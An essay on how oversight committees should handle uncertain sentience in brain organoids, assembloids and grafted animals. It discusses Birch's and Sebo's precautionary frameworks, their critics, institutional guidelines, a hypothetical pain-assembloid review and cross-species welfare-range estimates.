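Of the reasons for stopping a study, contradictory signs are the hardest to apply. Suppose that after minor surgery a mouse grimaces and keeps still, and a painkiller makes it relax and move about. If some weeks later it moves normally after a similar operation but still grimaces, its movement may no longer be a reliable sign of whether it is in pain. The committee should then pause the study, even though the mouse looks more active than after the first operation. To justify a pause, the committee should need evidence that a sign has changed since the earlier tests, not just a general worry that mice are hard to read. Without that requirement, researchers might object that the rule would end their work, because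 anyone can doubt any sign of distress.

The researchers ask for ethicists' advice before anyone lets the grafts mature for longer or tries the method in monkeys or other nonhuman primates. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute is also concerned about larger, longer-lived animals. Human cortical neurons take years to mature. A laboratory mouse rarely lives beyond two or three years, so it would die before its graft could develop very far, but a monkey can live for decades.

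## Choosing precautions when sentience is uncertain

An oversight committee has good reason to treat mice with human grafts as animals that can feel. It has much less evidence about organoids in a dish, and must approve or refuse experiments on them before the science is settled. If it waits for proof, it may allow suffering, but if it protects every clump of neurons, it may block research that could help people with Alzheimer's disease or spare laboratory mice.

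Jonathan Birch has worked out the most detailed rules for how to act while people still disagree about what can feel. The rules cover crabs, insects, fetuses, AI systems and organoids.

### When something becomes a sentience candidate

Birch's rules apply to sentience candidates, which must meet two conditions (Birch, 2024, *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*). The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making decisions that affect the system. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to work out what might harm the system and how to prevent that harm.

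To decide what is realistic, Birch looks for agreement among scientists about which positions are reasonable, even though they disagree about which is right. He calls this a meta-consensus and thinks it covers five positions, from the most restrictive to the most generous:

1. Sentience needs brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It needs mechanisms special to the mammalian neocortex.
3. Mammals need a neocortex for it, but other structures can do the same job, such as the corresponding part of a bird's brain.
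4. Even mammals can have a simple form of it without a neocortex, thanks to the midbrain and connected regions, but only vertebrates have it.
5. The midbrain is enough in mammals, and other structures can do the midbrain's job, such as the central complex in an insect's brain.

A system is a candidate if at least one of these positions implies that it is sentient. Adult insects are candidates because the fifth position implies that they are sentient. A patient whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not a candidate under any of the positions, which is why surgeons may remove the patient's organs. Birch also has a lower category, investigation priorities, for animals such as spiders and nematode worms that need more research before they can count as candidates. He puts penaeid shrimps in this category, although the 2021 review that he led recommended protecting them by law.

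Birch leaves the full version of integrated information theory off the list because he thinks it has no empirical support. Kidney organoids are therefore not sentience candidates, even though that theory cannot rule out their sentience.

The requirement that we know what might harm the system could count against protecting organoids, because we don't know what would be good or bad for them. Birch answers that we know something about the circuits behind pain, and that an organoid might develop versions of them that fire unpredictably. This gives a committee at least one risk to guard against.

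### Proportionate precautions

If a crab or an organoid is a sentience candidate, anyone whose decisions might make it suffer has to consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk, but they don't have to treat it as certainly sentient. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch derives this requirement from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people do too little to prevent it.

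Birch thinks our uncertainty is too severe for the more obvious method, which is to multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the harm it would suffer and compare the result with the burden of protecting it. Experts' opinions about organoids vary widely, and nobody can supply a precise probability that the others would accept. He still expects review boards to compare risks in broad terms, for instance by asking whether a known harm to a mouse is any easier to justify than a speculative harm to an organoid.

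How much inconvenience people should accept to protect a crab is partly a question of values, on which a neuroscientist has no special authority. Birch would therefore give the decision to citizens' panels of 150 to 450 people, who would hear from experts and then judge each proposed precaution by four tests:

- **Permissibility in principle:** whether the measure would violate values that no precaution should override.
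- **Adequacy:** whether it would reduce the risk enough.
- **Reasonable necessity:** whether something less burdensome would work as well.
- **Consistency:** whether it fits the way we treat similar risks elsewhere.

Experts decide which beings are candidates for sentience, and a panel chooses the precautions. Birch wants panels to revisit their decisions periodically and whenever important new evidence appears.

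### The brainstem rule

In 2021 Birch and Heather Browning proposed extending the UK's law on animal experiments to potentially sentient organoids. That left open which organoids qualify. Birch now proposes a brainstem rule. If an organoid develops a working brainstem, or connects to one, and the brainstem regulates its arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking, the organoid is a sentience candidate, however small it is. An artificial device that did the brainstem's job would also satisfy the rule.

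Birch chose the brainstem because scientists with very different theories agree that a human cannot be conscious without one. Some think feeling arises there, while others think it arises in the cortex and the brainstem only switches it on, a role Birch compares to that of a computer's power cable. On either view, an ordinary cortical organoid lacks something it would need to be conscious.

This agreement is less helpful once an organoid has a brainstem. Scientists who think that feeling depends on the cortex will not conclude that the organoid can feel, because they think the brainstem only supports the cortex. The rule then depends on the midbrain theories alone. This is consistent with the rest of Birch's framework, which needs only one reasonable theory to make something a candidate.

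The greater danger is that laboratories will assume tissue without a working brainstem cannot be a sentience candidate. Birch treats a working brainstem as sufficient for candidate status, but not necessary. A large assembloid of thalamus and cortex might therefore become a candidate without one.

Birch suggests two ways to respond when an organoid becomes a sentience candidate. Governments could ban that type of organoid, for a fixed time or indefinitely, while allowing simpler ones. He compares this to the legal limit on embryo research, which also restricts what researchers can learn to avoid a small risk of creating something sentient. Governments could instead require a licence, as they do for animal experiments. A review board would weigh the harms against the benefits and ask whether an organoid without a brainstem would serve the same purpose.

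He does not choose between them, and he thinks that different organoids might need different treatment. His test of consistency seems to favour licensing. Scientists may experiment under licence on mice, which almost certainly feel, so it is hard to justify a complete ban on experiments on tissue that only might feel. A ban could also send researchers back to mice. Laboratories create their mice too, by breeding them, which weakens the objection that it is worse to create a new kind of sufferer than to use an existing kind.

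### Sebo's threshold

The philosopher Jeff Sebo is more willing to use numbers. In a 2023 paper on AI systems, he and Robert Long argued that we should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they counted one in a thousand as non-negligible. They reasoned from ordinary risks, such as a drunk driver who has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone on the way home and can't ignore that chance just because probably nobody will die. Sebo and Long meant the figure to be uncontroversial, since philosophers who think we may ignore tiny risks usually have much smaller ones in mind.

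Passing the threshold entitles a being to *some* consideration but does not determine how much. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo describes two options. We can multiply the harm by the probability that it will occur, or we can take precautions as if it certainly will.

Weighting suffering by the probability of sentience can lead to very different laboratory decisions than assuming sentience does. Suppose researchers could replace 100 mice with 100 assembloids, each with a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, and that a sentient assembloid would suffer as much as a mouse. If we weight by probability, the assembloids together count for a tenth of a mouse, and the researchers should switch. If we assume that every assembloid is sentient, they gain nothing by switching. That can't be right, because it treats a remote possibility like a near certainty.

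Weighting an assembloid's interests by its chance of being sentient is difficult because nobody knows whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. Under the threshold, someone who gives integrated information theory even a 1% chance of being true may also have to give some consideration to a kidney organoid. Sebo could accept this and give the kidney organoid almost no weight. Birch avoids the problem by excluding the theory, but he then has to defend the exclusion.

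### Objections to Birch

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) argue that both men do not accept everything their principles imply. One of the two critics is tempted to conclude that humans deserve less priority than they get, while the other would rather give up or qualify the principles.

One objection to precaution is that it does not favour any particular side. We should restrict fishing now if we most want to avoid hurting fish, but wait for stronger evidence if we most want to avoid harming people who catch and eat them. Jackson reports a similar objection from Tomasz Żuradzki about organoids. We might permit research on tissue that can suffer, or forbid research on tissue that cannot, and a precautionary approach assumes that the first mistake is worse. That assumption needs a defence, because the second mistake harms people who are ill.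 Jackson replies that precaution does not have to mean a ban, since committees can try to minimise possible suffering without eliminating it, as they do for animals. This is a good answer to the worry about bans, but even a review takes time and money.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also doubt that Birch needs a special principle of precaution. Ordinary good sense already justifies giving up one unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing a thousand, because the expected loss is ten. Under a distinctively precautionary rule, we would sometimes give up more than the expected loss, for example ten units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500. Birch does not make clear whether he wants such a rule. His book opens with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly believed she was unconscious and kept her intubated for months without sedation. Ordinary reasoning is enough to condemn this, since sedating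 her would have had little downside. Birch's framework is more useful for organoids, where people cannot agree on even a rough probability of sentience.

The critics object most strongly to the citizens' panels. In a group of several hundred, few people could say much. Someone would have to choose which theories and policies the panel discussed, and if experts did, a crucial step would not be democratic. The panel members would also all be human, and humans tend to protect human interests. Suppose we instead gave each species seats based on its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience. If there are about 10¹⁹ insects, each 10% likely to have a millionth of a human's sentience, insects would get roughly a hundred seats for every human one. Such a panel might find it proportionate to demolish London because so many insects die there every year.

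Birch has a good answer to the example of London. His principles forbid causing *gratuitous* suffering. They do not require us to minimize the total suffering of all creatures, and living in a city is a defensible activity. But this answer relies heavily on what "defensible" and "proportionate" mean, and the critics are right that he leaves most of that to the panels. In a debate about organoids, patients who hope for a treatment could speak for themselves, unlike the organoids. The critics concede that the alternatives are unattractive too, including leaving the decisions to politicians or scientists, holding a general vote, or doing nothing.

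Another question is why Birch takes midbrain theories seriously but dismisses the view, defended by some scientists, that plants are sentient. One reason is that midbrain theories explain something we can observe, such as the apparent distress of children born with almost no cortex. Birch does not need everyone to find that evidence convincing, only to agree that it is relevant. His exclusion of integrated information theory is harder to defend, because that theory has at least inspired a useful test for unresponsive patients. He would say that the test supports only a modest claim about human brains, not the claim that every integrated system is conscious. That seems correct, but it shows how much depends on who decides which theories to take seriously.

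### Objections to Sebo

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think Sebo's position is more radical than he admits. He takes seriously the ideas that insects matter morally, that everyone who matters has an equal stake in life, and that we can add up welfare across individuals. Together, these ideas seem to imply that a runaway trolley should hit one human stranger rather than two ants.

Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the idea that, if a large population of ants would enjoy more pleasure in total than a population of humans, we should prefer the ants, other things being equal. He accepts this conclusion in principle. He also discusses "Pascal's bugging", in which even a minute probability that microbes are sentient, multiplied by their enormous numbers, could outweigh everything else.

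Sebo mainly gives practical reasons for not acting on these conclusions: we have special relationships with other people, know better how to help them, and can't look after anyone else unless we look after ourselves. He recommends starting with policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this too mild. They say that if the interests of insects and fish vastly outweigh ours, it is strange to advise people only to put themselves first a little less often.

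This is a fair criticism of the full set of assumptions, but not of the threshold alone. The problem comes from giving all beings an equal stake and adding up their interests without limit. Someone can reject either assumption and still think that a one in a thousand chance of sentience is too large to ignore. The enormous numbers also don't arise for a laboratory with a few dozen assembloids.

### Whether organoid sentience is a live possibility

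Sceptics say the argument for precautions confuses two meanings of "possible". An organoid's sentience is possible in the sense that nobody can disprove it, but so is a thermostat's. They think a duty to take precautions requires a possibility supported by some evidence, and they find none in the markers used to assess sentience in animals or in theories of consciousness. Panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present in the basic constituents of matter, would make organoids conscious, but it wouldn't show whether anything feels bad to them.

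Birch agrees with the sceptics about today's cortical organoids but disagrees about what should count as a warning sign in future ones. He would take precautions if one reasonable theory implied that an organoid was sentient. Some sceptics would wait until physical signs, such as working circuits between thalamus and cortex, matched the predictions of more than one theory. Croxford and Bayne are also unwilling to rely on a single theory.

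Requiring several theories to agree protects against false alarms, but it can miss sentient tissue because the theories disagree about which tissue matters. A midbrain organoid that met every condition of the midbrain theories would still have no global workspace, so it might never trigger a warning under this stricter rule, even if the midbrain theories were true. Birch's lower threshold is therefore better for deciding when to review an experiment. A ban would harm patients much more than a review, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before imposing one.

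### Whether to look for the line

If researchers knew exactly when neural tissue begins to feel, they could stay below that point, but finding it might require creating tissue that suffers. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) compares researchers to blindfolded children playing the party game, because they do not know whether their experiments hurt anything and will keep guessing until someone finds out what consciousness requires.

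McKeown considers two policies. Researchers could try to create conscious organoids, learn what makes them conscious, and then keep all later ones from becoming so. Or they could continue with medical research, accept that they may create something that suffers, and not plan to stop if they do. He chooses the second. The best models of brain disorders will probably be complex assembloids, and some may be useful only if they can be distressed. For example, researchers already use organoids to study post-traumatic stress disorder, but they can measure only the chemistry of stress, whereas the disorder is so terrible because of how it feels.

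He admits that this puts humans first and is open to the charge of speciesism. His defence is that society already accepts animal suffering for the sake of medicine. (He is candid about his own inconsistencies, too. He thinks that fish probably suffer when he catches them, and he still goes fishing.)

The comparison with animals does not justify continuing without precautions. Researchers who use mice have to limit the animals' pain, and they often have to end an experiment early if the pain becomes too severe. If organoids are like mice, the same rules should apply to them. The policy he rejects also has a problem, because without a test that works on tissue in a dish, researchers who set out to create a conscious organoid could not tell whether they had succeeded.

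A better policy, between his two, is to watch for warning signs in organoids grown for other reasons and to learn more about consciousness from people and animals, without trying to make anything suffer. Jackson gives a reason not to avoid the subject altogether: if ignorance excused treating organoids as unfeeling, scientists would have an incentive to remain ignorant.

### What institutions have proposed

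No country has a law designed for neural organoids, and most existing guidance is voluntary. The International Society for Stem Cell Research issued its main guidelines in 2021. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which met in Singapore in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026, makes recommendations for the UK. The report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference followed in September. In October, the Nuffield Council announced a group of regulators, funders and tissue banks that will write guidance for British laboratories (*New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*).

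| Source | What triggers extra review | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| International stem cell society | Nothing about an organoid in a dish; grafts go to animal research committees | No type of organoid in a dish | Whether older organoids or assembloids will need special review |
| Ishida and colleagues | Concerns about consciousness, with a response in proportion | Its summary proposes no ban | How to treat organoids with new capacities, for which it wants adaptable rules |
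| Nuffield Council on Bioethics, report | Brain-like complexity, links to a body or computer, grafts at sensitive stages, or aims such as reproducing pain | No new legal bans, but tissue banks should refuse foreign projects that fall below UK standards | Where any red lines should be |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics, Stakeholder Alliance | Its guidance has yet to say | Nothing so far | What "sentience" should mean for organoids |
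| 2025 Asilomar Conference | It asks for clear direction on this | Nothing; participants were wary of rigid prohibitions | The criteria, which a later draft of guidelines would supply |

The Nuffield report is the most useful to a review committee because it names features the committee can check. It treats them as reasons for closer scrutiny, not as proof that an experiment is wrong. It advises against new legislation for now, on the grounds that organoids are models of brain tissue and lack the complexity that might indicate sentience. It also calls for every British institution, including companies, to keep a record of its organoid projects, because nobody knows how many there are or how complex they have become.

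Ishida and colleagues stress that organoids differ from older cell cultures only in degree, which is a helpful corrective to talk of "mini-brains". But differences of degree can add up, and the paper's statement that organoids do not mature beyond parts of an early prenatal brain already looks dated given Paola Arlotta's five-year-old neurons. Ishida's co-authors include Browning, who favours precautions, and Brett Kagan, whose company sells computers that contain living neurons. Agreement between people with such different interests carries some weight, though it may also explain why the recommendations are so general.

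China went further in one respect in April 2025, when a national ethics committee issued what the Nuffield Council on Bioethics believes are the world's first guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialist review committees, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and monitoring for signs of consciousness using electrical recordings checked against other biological markers. The guidelines do not yet include numerical limits, so a laboratory could not be sure when it had broken them.

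Commercial research is the largest gap in oversight. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month and does not require customers to say what they intend to do with them, which a university committee would at least ask.

### A laboratory plans a larger assembloid

A hypothetical British laboratory has copied Pașca's four-part pain pathway, which joins sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids. It wants to test a drug that should help the brain dampen pain. The assembloid lacks the descending pathway that dampens pain, which in people begins partly in the midbrain and runs through the lower brainstem. The laboratory plans to add midbrain and lower brainstem organoids, keep the six-part assembloid alive for a year, and apply capsaicin every week. The alternative is to test the drug on 200 mice after injuring their nerves.

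Neither the stem cell society's guidelines nor British law would require special review of the experiment. The Nuffield report would recommend it because the experiment aims to reproduce a pain response in an unusually complex model. The laboratory should seek a review voluntarily.

The assembloid would not be a sentience candidate under the brainstem rule on its first day, because a lump of midbrain tissue is not a working brainstem. But the laboratory is trying to make the tissue work and might succeed within a year, so the committee should plan for that outcome now.

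Reviewers should first ask for a simpler experiment. To find out whether the drug strengthens the signals that damp down pain, the laboratory may need only sensory, spinal and lower brainstem tissue, with electrodes supplying the signal that would normally come from the midbrain. This version leaves out the midbrain, thalamus and cortex, the parts that the leading theories connect with feeling. If it answers the question, there is no good reason to build the larger version.

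Suppose that it doesn't, because the drug acts on the midbrain itself. The committee could then approve the six-part assembloid on these conditions:

- The laboratory first leaves out the thalamus and cortex, and adds them only if the results require it.
- It records electrical activity continuously and uses capsaicin no more often than the experiment needs.
- If the tissue begins to alternate between two lasting states, as in sleep and waking, the laboratory briefly silences the midbrain part to see whether the alternation stops.
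- If it does stop, the laboratory treats the assembloid as a sentience candidate, gives it no more capsaicin, and returns to the committee before making another.

Silencing the midbrain matters because cortical organoids switch between quiet periods and bursts of activity even without a brainstem. If the laboratory skipped this step, it might raise a false alarm over a pattern unrelated to arousal.

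These conditions do fairly well on Birch's four tests. They violate nobody's rights, and they add little work, since the laboratory would be recording the activity anyway. They are consistent with the treatment of mice, which would more certainly suffer if the experiment used them instead. They are weakest on adequacy, because the recordings might reveal a working brainstem but would not reveal feeling that arose in the cortex without one. The committee should therefore review the experiment again before the laboratory adds the thalamus and cortex, even if no cycles have appeared.

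A sceptic would think most of these precautions unnecessary, and McKeown would let the experiment continue after the cycles began, but neither has a strong reason to object to a pause. The laboratory would lose a few weeks while the committee met, and could keep the assembloid alive in the meantime, with a drug to reduce its activity.

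## Comparing the interests of different kinds of beings

A committee choosing between 200 mice and a batch of assembloids will want to know which option would involve less suffering. That depends on how many beings there are, how likely each one is to be sentient, how intensely it would suffer if it is, and for how long. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them:

expected suffering = number × probability of sentience × intensity × duration

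Intensity is the hardest of these to determine. Fischer and Sebo (2023) use an elephant and an ant to explain it in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*. A creature's welfare range is the distance between its worst and best possible states. Suppose that on a scale from −1 to 1, an elephant's welfare ranges from −0.9 to 0.9, but an ant's only from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be is at −0.09, while an ant that is 50% as badly off as it can be is at −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, although the ant is much closer to its own limit. If we also multiply by the number of animals, 20 such ants matter as much as the elephant.

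This formula rests on several disputed assumptions. It counts only good and bad experiences, so a mouse's painless death counts as no loss unless we include the pleasure the mouse would have had. It gives equal pains equal weight. It adds pains across individuals, which Korsgaard distrusts, and it leaves out the rights that Regan thought no total could override. It also treats a 1% chance that 100 beings are suffering as exactly as bad as the certainty that one is.

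The formula also needs a scale on which one condition can be twice as bad as another, and most welfare assessments do not have one. Fischer's *Beyond ordinal scales* describes a standard method that grades an animal's problems from A (none) to E (very severe), but the step from E to D need not be as big as the step from C to B. Some economists have put numbers on such grades anyway. One index gives an animal 0 to 4 points for violations of each of five requirements, such as freedom from hunger, then divides the total by 15 and subtracts the result from 1. An animal with moderate violations of all five, at 2 points each, scores one third. The index assumes that the five requirements are equally important and that every point represents the same loss of welfare, and there is no obvious reason to believe either.

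### Estimating welfare ranges

Comparing welfare between species is harder than comparing it within one. If one of two injured sheep limps more than the other, it may be in more pain, or it may be in the same pain and show it more. Heather Browning argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right unless we assume that the animals are similar in some relevant way. This assumption is fairly safe for two sheep, but not for a sheep and a salmon.

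The research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to estimate the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species in a project that ran from May 2021 to October 2022. Bob Fischer, a philosopher at Texas State University, wrote up the results. The team began with theories of what good and bad feelings are for. An animal may use them to recognise what is good for it, compare its options, or learn. On any of these theories, animals with richer emotions and more complex ways of representing the world and making decisions might also have more intense feelings. The team therefore searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits that could serve as proxies (indirect evidence) for intensity, such as parental care and the ability to drop a learned response when it no longer brings a reward.

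Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned the traits into numbers.

1. Reviewers judged how likely each species was to have each trait. "Likely yes", for example, meant a probability of 75% to 100%. If they found no research, they recorded "unknown", which counted as zero.
2. A computer simulated each species 10,000 times, giving it traits at random according to those probabilities.
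3. The team added up the traits, giving five times the weight to those it was most confident about, and compared the total with a human's. It assumed that humans have every trait.
4. Eight models converted the totals into welfare ranges. One simply divided the animal's total by the human total, so an animal with half the human total got 0.5. If a model cubed the totals first, the same animal got 0.125.
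5. The team adjusted for the chance that some animals have more moments of experience per second than we do, then multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient.

The published figures also include a ninth model, based on neuron count, with the same weight as each of the others. A human's welfare range is 1.

| Animal | Probability of sentience (median) | Welfare range, adjusted for that probability (median) | 5th to 95th percentile |
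|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.90 | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.78 | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.33 | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.42 | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.31 (borrowed from crabs) | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.31 | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.22 | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
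| Silkworms | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figures compare only how intense experiences can be at a given moment, so they don't imply that three chickens are worth one person. Total capacity for welfare also depends on lifespan. An animal with half a human's welfare range that lives for 10 years, against a human's 80, has a sixteenth of a human's total capacity. The figures already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying them by that probability again in the formula above would count it twice.

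Rethink Priorities illustrates the use of welfare ranges with an example about hens. If a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, and a caged hen is half as badly off as she could be while a cage-free hen is a quarter as badly off, then moving one hen out of a cage for a year gains a quarter of her range. That equals 2.5% of what a year of full health is worth to a person. The gain per hen is small, but a single reform can affect millions of hens.

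The intervals are extremely wide. For pigs, the top is about 200 times the bottom, so the interval covers both the view that pigs hardly matter and the view that they feel as intensely as we do. Most of that width comes from the neuron model, which gives pigs about 0.005 and has 11% of the total weight, enough to determine the 5th percentile. Without that model, Duffy gets an interval for pigs of 0.199 to 1.069, and the median hardly changes.

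The figures for fish are low because the team took its starting probabilities of sentience from earlier estimates that did not cover salmon or carp, so it gave both fish the starting probability it used for crabs. The experiments on trout make that choice hard to justify. If salmon had the same probability of sentience as chickens, their median would be roughly 0.15, not 0.056. The low starting probability also helps to explain why bees score higher than salmon, a result that Rethink Priorities itself finds implausible. Dividing each median by the probability of sentience, a rough correction, gives about 0.17 for both bees and salmon.

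Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders and is more committed to some broader claims. Assuming that welfare consists of good and bad experiences and that the animals are sentient, it gives a 65% probability that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another. It gives a 60% probability that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of the nonhuman vertebrates' ranges.

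Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, argues that the project deserves very little confidence, even though it is the most comprehensive effort so far. The project counts both shrimp and bonobos as social, though bonobos probably have much more complicated social lives. A list of 5,000 traits would probably favour cleverer animals more than a short list does. It is also unclear why some traits should matter. Anxiety, for instance, might crowd out other emotions without making an animal's worst experiences worse.

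Fischer replied that he agreed with all these limitations and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He said more research on fish and flies would probably raise their scores, while measuring traits by degree would lower some. He called the models "toy models", which make sense only to someone who already expects differences between species to be small and wants evidence before accepting a large one. The figures therefore partly reflect where the team placed the burden of proof. Someone who expected large differences, and wanted evidence before accepting small ones, could reach much lower numbers from the same traits.

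### Counting neurons

Counting neurons would be much simpler. Shriver notes in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the same project, that several writers have proposed this as a rough guide, including Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, and William MacAskill in a draft of *What We Owe the Future*. Neuron counts are measurable in principle, and using them is better than ignoring animals altogether. They also match most people's sense of which animals matter more, since humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, chimpanzees more than dogs, and dogs more than chickens.

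A chicken has about 220 million neurons, so if we weight welfare by neuron count, a human's welfare counts about 390 times as much as a chicken's. Shriver compares raising the welfare of ten humans by two points each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 points. He puts the chickens' gain at 12.82 human points and concludes that the humans should come first. But he seems to have counted only one point per chicken instead of two. The correct figure is 25.64, so even by neuron count we should help the chickens.

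Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. A cow provides 405,000 calories of beef, about 135 times as much as a chicken provides. Someone who wants to cause less animal suffering and will eat one or the other should choose beef unless a cow's suffering counts for more than that of 135 chickens, and no plausible neuron ratio is that high. (This assumes that cows and chickens have equally bad lives for equally long, and it ignores the effect of cattle on the climate.)

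Shriver's main objection is that nobody has explained why more neurons should make pain more intense. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but large bodies need many neurons to run them, and neurons differ in how fast they fire and how many connections they have. The relationship isn't simple in humans either, and neural activity seems to matter more than the number of neurons. Chronic pain usually goes with a smaller volume in the brain regions linked to pain. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a computer to tell from a brain scan whether someone was in acute physical pain. It was over 90% accurate, using reduced activity in some places as well as increased activity in others.

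Defenders of neuron counts can answer that pain must require some processing capacity, for example to represent where the body hurts and how badly. Shriver accepts this, but if those abilities are what matter, we can look for them directly. Rethink Priorities concluded that neuron counts should not be the sole measure but that we cannot dismiss them entirely, so it still gave them a ninth of the weight.

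The two approaches differ less in how they rank species than in how quickly welfare ranges shrink as neuron counts fall. In a comment on Brobin's article, Vasco Grilo reported that raising the neuron ratio to the power of 0.188 reproduces the project's later estimates fairly well. With that exponent, a chicken's neuron ratio of 1/390 gives a welfare range of about a third. Brobin suggests that animals may need more neurons to have more of the traits on the list. If so, the main question is how much those traits have to do with the intensity of feeling, which can't be determined by counting neurons.

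### Giving the same pain a different weight

So far in this report, an animal's pain has counted for less only if it is less intense or less likely to exist. On views like Shelly Kagan's, the *same* pain counts for more in a being with a more sophisticated mind. Philosophers call such views hierarchical, and call views like Singer's, on which equal pains count equally, unitarian.

Two people might agree that a mouse's burn matters a tenth as much as a technician's but disagree about why. One thinks the mouse feels a tenth of the pain, while the other thinks it feels just as much pain but that a mouse's pain counts a tenth as much. Evidence that mice feel pain as intensely as we do would change the first person's mind but not the second's.

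Anyone who accepts a hierarchy of moral status has to multiply the formula's result by a further number for status. If a mouse feels half as much as a person and its pain has a fifth of the weight, its burn counts for a tenth of the person's. This risks penalising the mouse twice for having a simpler mind, because mental sophistication is also part of the evidence for intensity. A simpler mind might both feel less and matter less, but each claim needs its own argument. Rethink Priorities thinks hierarchy is very hard to defend, though it accepts that anyone who believes in it should discount the estimates. It also thinks that dropping the assumption that only experiences matter would reduce the figures for animals by about two thirds and not much more, which would still leave pigs at about 0.17.

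### Whether human tissue counts for more

In *Weighing the moral status of brain organoids and research animals*, Koplin (2024) argues that a sentient human brain organoid should not have priority over a laboratory mouse, contrary to what someone who gives human pain extra weight might expect. He does not deny that typical humans have a higher moral status than animals, but argues that none of the leading justifications for that status applies to brain organoids.

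We can test this against the justifications philosophers have offered. An organoid does not reason or make plans, and a mouse comes closer to doing so, so the view that humans matter more because of these abilities does not favor the organoid. Appeals to species membership and potential exclude it too, as the comparison with embryos showed. It also has no part in the practices Diamond emphasizes, such as giving someone a name and a place at the table. Kagan's idea of beings that could have been persons might include it, since the donor's cells could perhaps have become part of an embryo, but the same reasoning would extend that status to a skin sample.

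Koplin also sees no good reason to care more about the well-being of human organoids than about the well-being of organoids grown from another species. That seems right if both kinds would feel the same things. Human neurons mature slowly and might eventually form more complex circuits, but then the reason for greater concern would be that complexity rather than human origin.

He concludes that organoids should not get *more* consideration than animals, which leaves open whether they should get less. On a hierarchical view they probably should, at least while their minds, if they have any, are simpler than a mouse's.

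### Comparisons across substrates

Koplin's argument settles how much weight to give an organoid's suffering, but not how intense that suffering would be. Behavioral proxies such as parental care can't be used to estimate intensity in tissue that is incapable of behavior.

Fischer and Sebo discuss a more extreme version of this problem, comparing carbon-based animals with silicon-based AI systems. When we compare a dog with a person, we assume that their feelings have broadly similar origins, structures and functions, so we can use the same proxies for both. That assumption may fail for AI systems. Even if an AI system has a state that makes it avoid things, as pain does in us, we might have no way to tell how bad that state is compared with a given kind of human pain.

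They nevertheless give four reasons for cautious optimism. First, people once thought comparisons between two humans were hopeless, and later thought the same of comparisons between species, but researchers found ways to make both well enough for some purposes. Second, rough comparisons are often sufficient. If we can save either an elephant or an ant from a burning house, it may be enough to know that the elephant is somewhat likely to suffer somewhat more. Third, AI systems, unlike ants, might one day give us trustworthy reports of their experiences. Fourth, if welfare consists partly of something other than experience, such as satisfied desires, some of it may be easier to observe.

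Organoids are hard to compare with other beings because their organisation differs from a brain's and evolution never shaped an organoid as a whole to avoid anything, not because of the material they are made of. Two of the four reasons give little help, because an organoid can't report its feelings and has no evident desires to satisfy. Past successful comparisons are only mildly encouraging, since each relied on shared behaviour or shared ancestry. The remaining point, about rough comparisons, is quite useful for organoids.

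### Replacing 100 mice with 1,000 organoids

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory plans an experiment on 100 mice that are certain to suffer. It could instead use organoids for the same length of time, but it would need 1,000 of them because organoids vary so much. Let *p* be the probability that the organoids are sentient and *r* the intensity of a sentient organoid's suffering relative to a mouse's. If each mouse's suffering counts as one unit, the expected suffering is 100 units for the mice and 1,000 × *p* × *r* for the organoids. Using organoids therefore increases expected suffering only if *p* × *r* is greater than 0.1.

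| Probability that the organoids are sentient | Intensity relative to a mouse | Organoids' expected suffering (mice = 100) | Is the swap worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 50 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 | Equal |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 250 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 0.03 | 15 | No |

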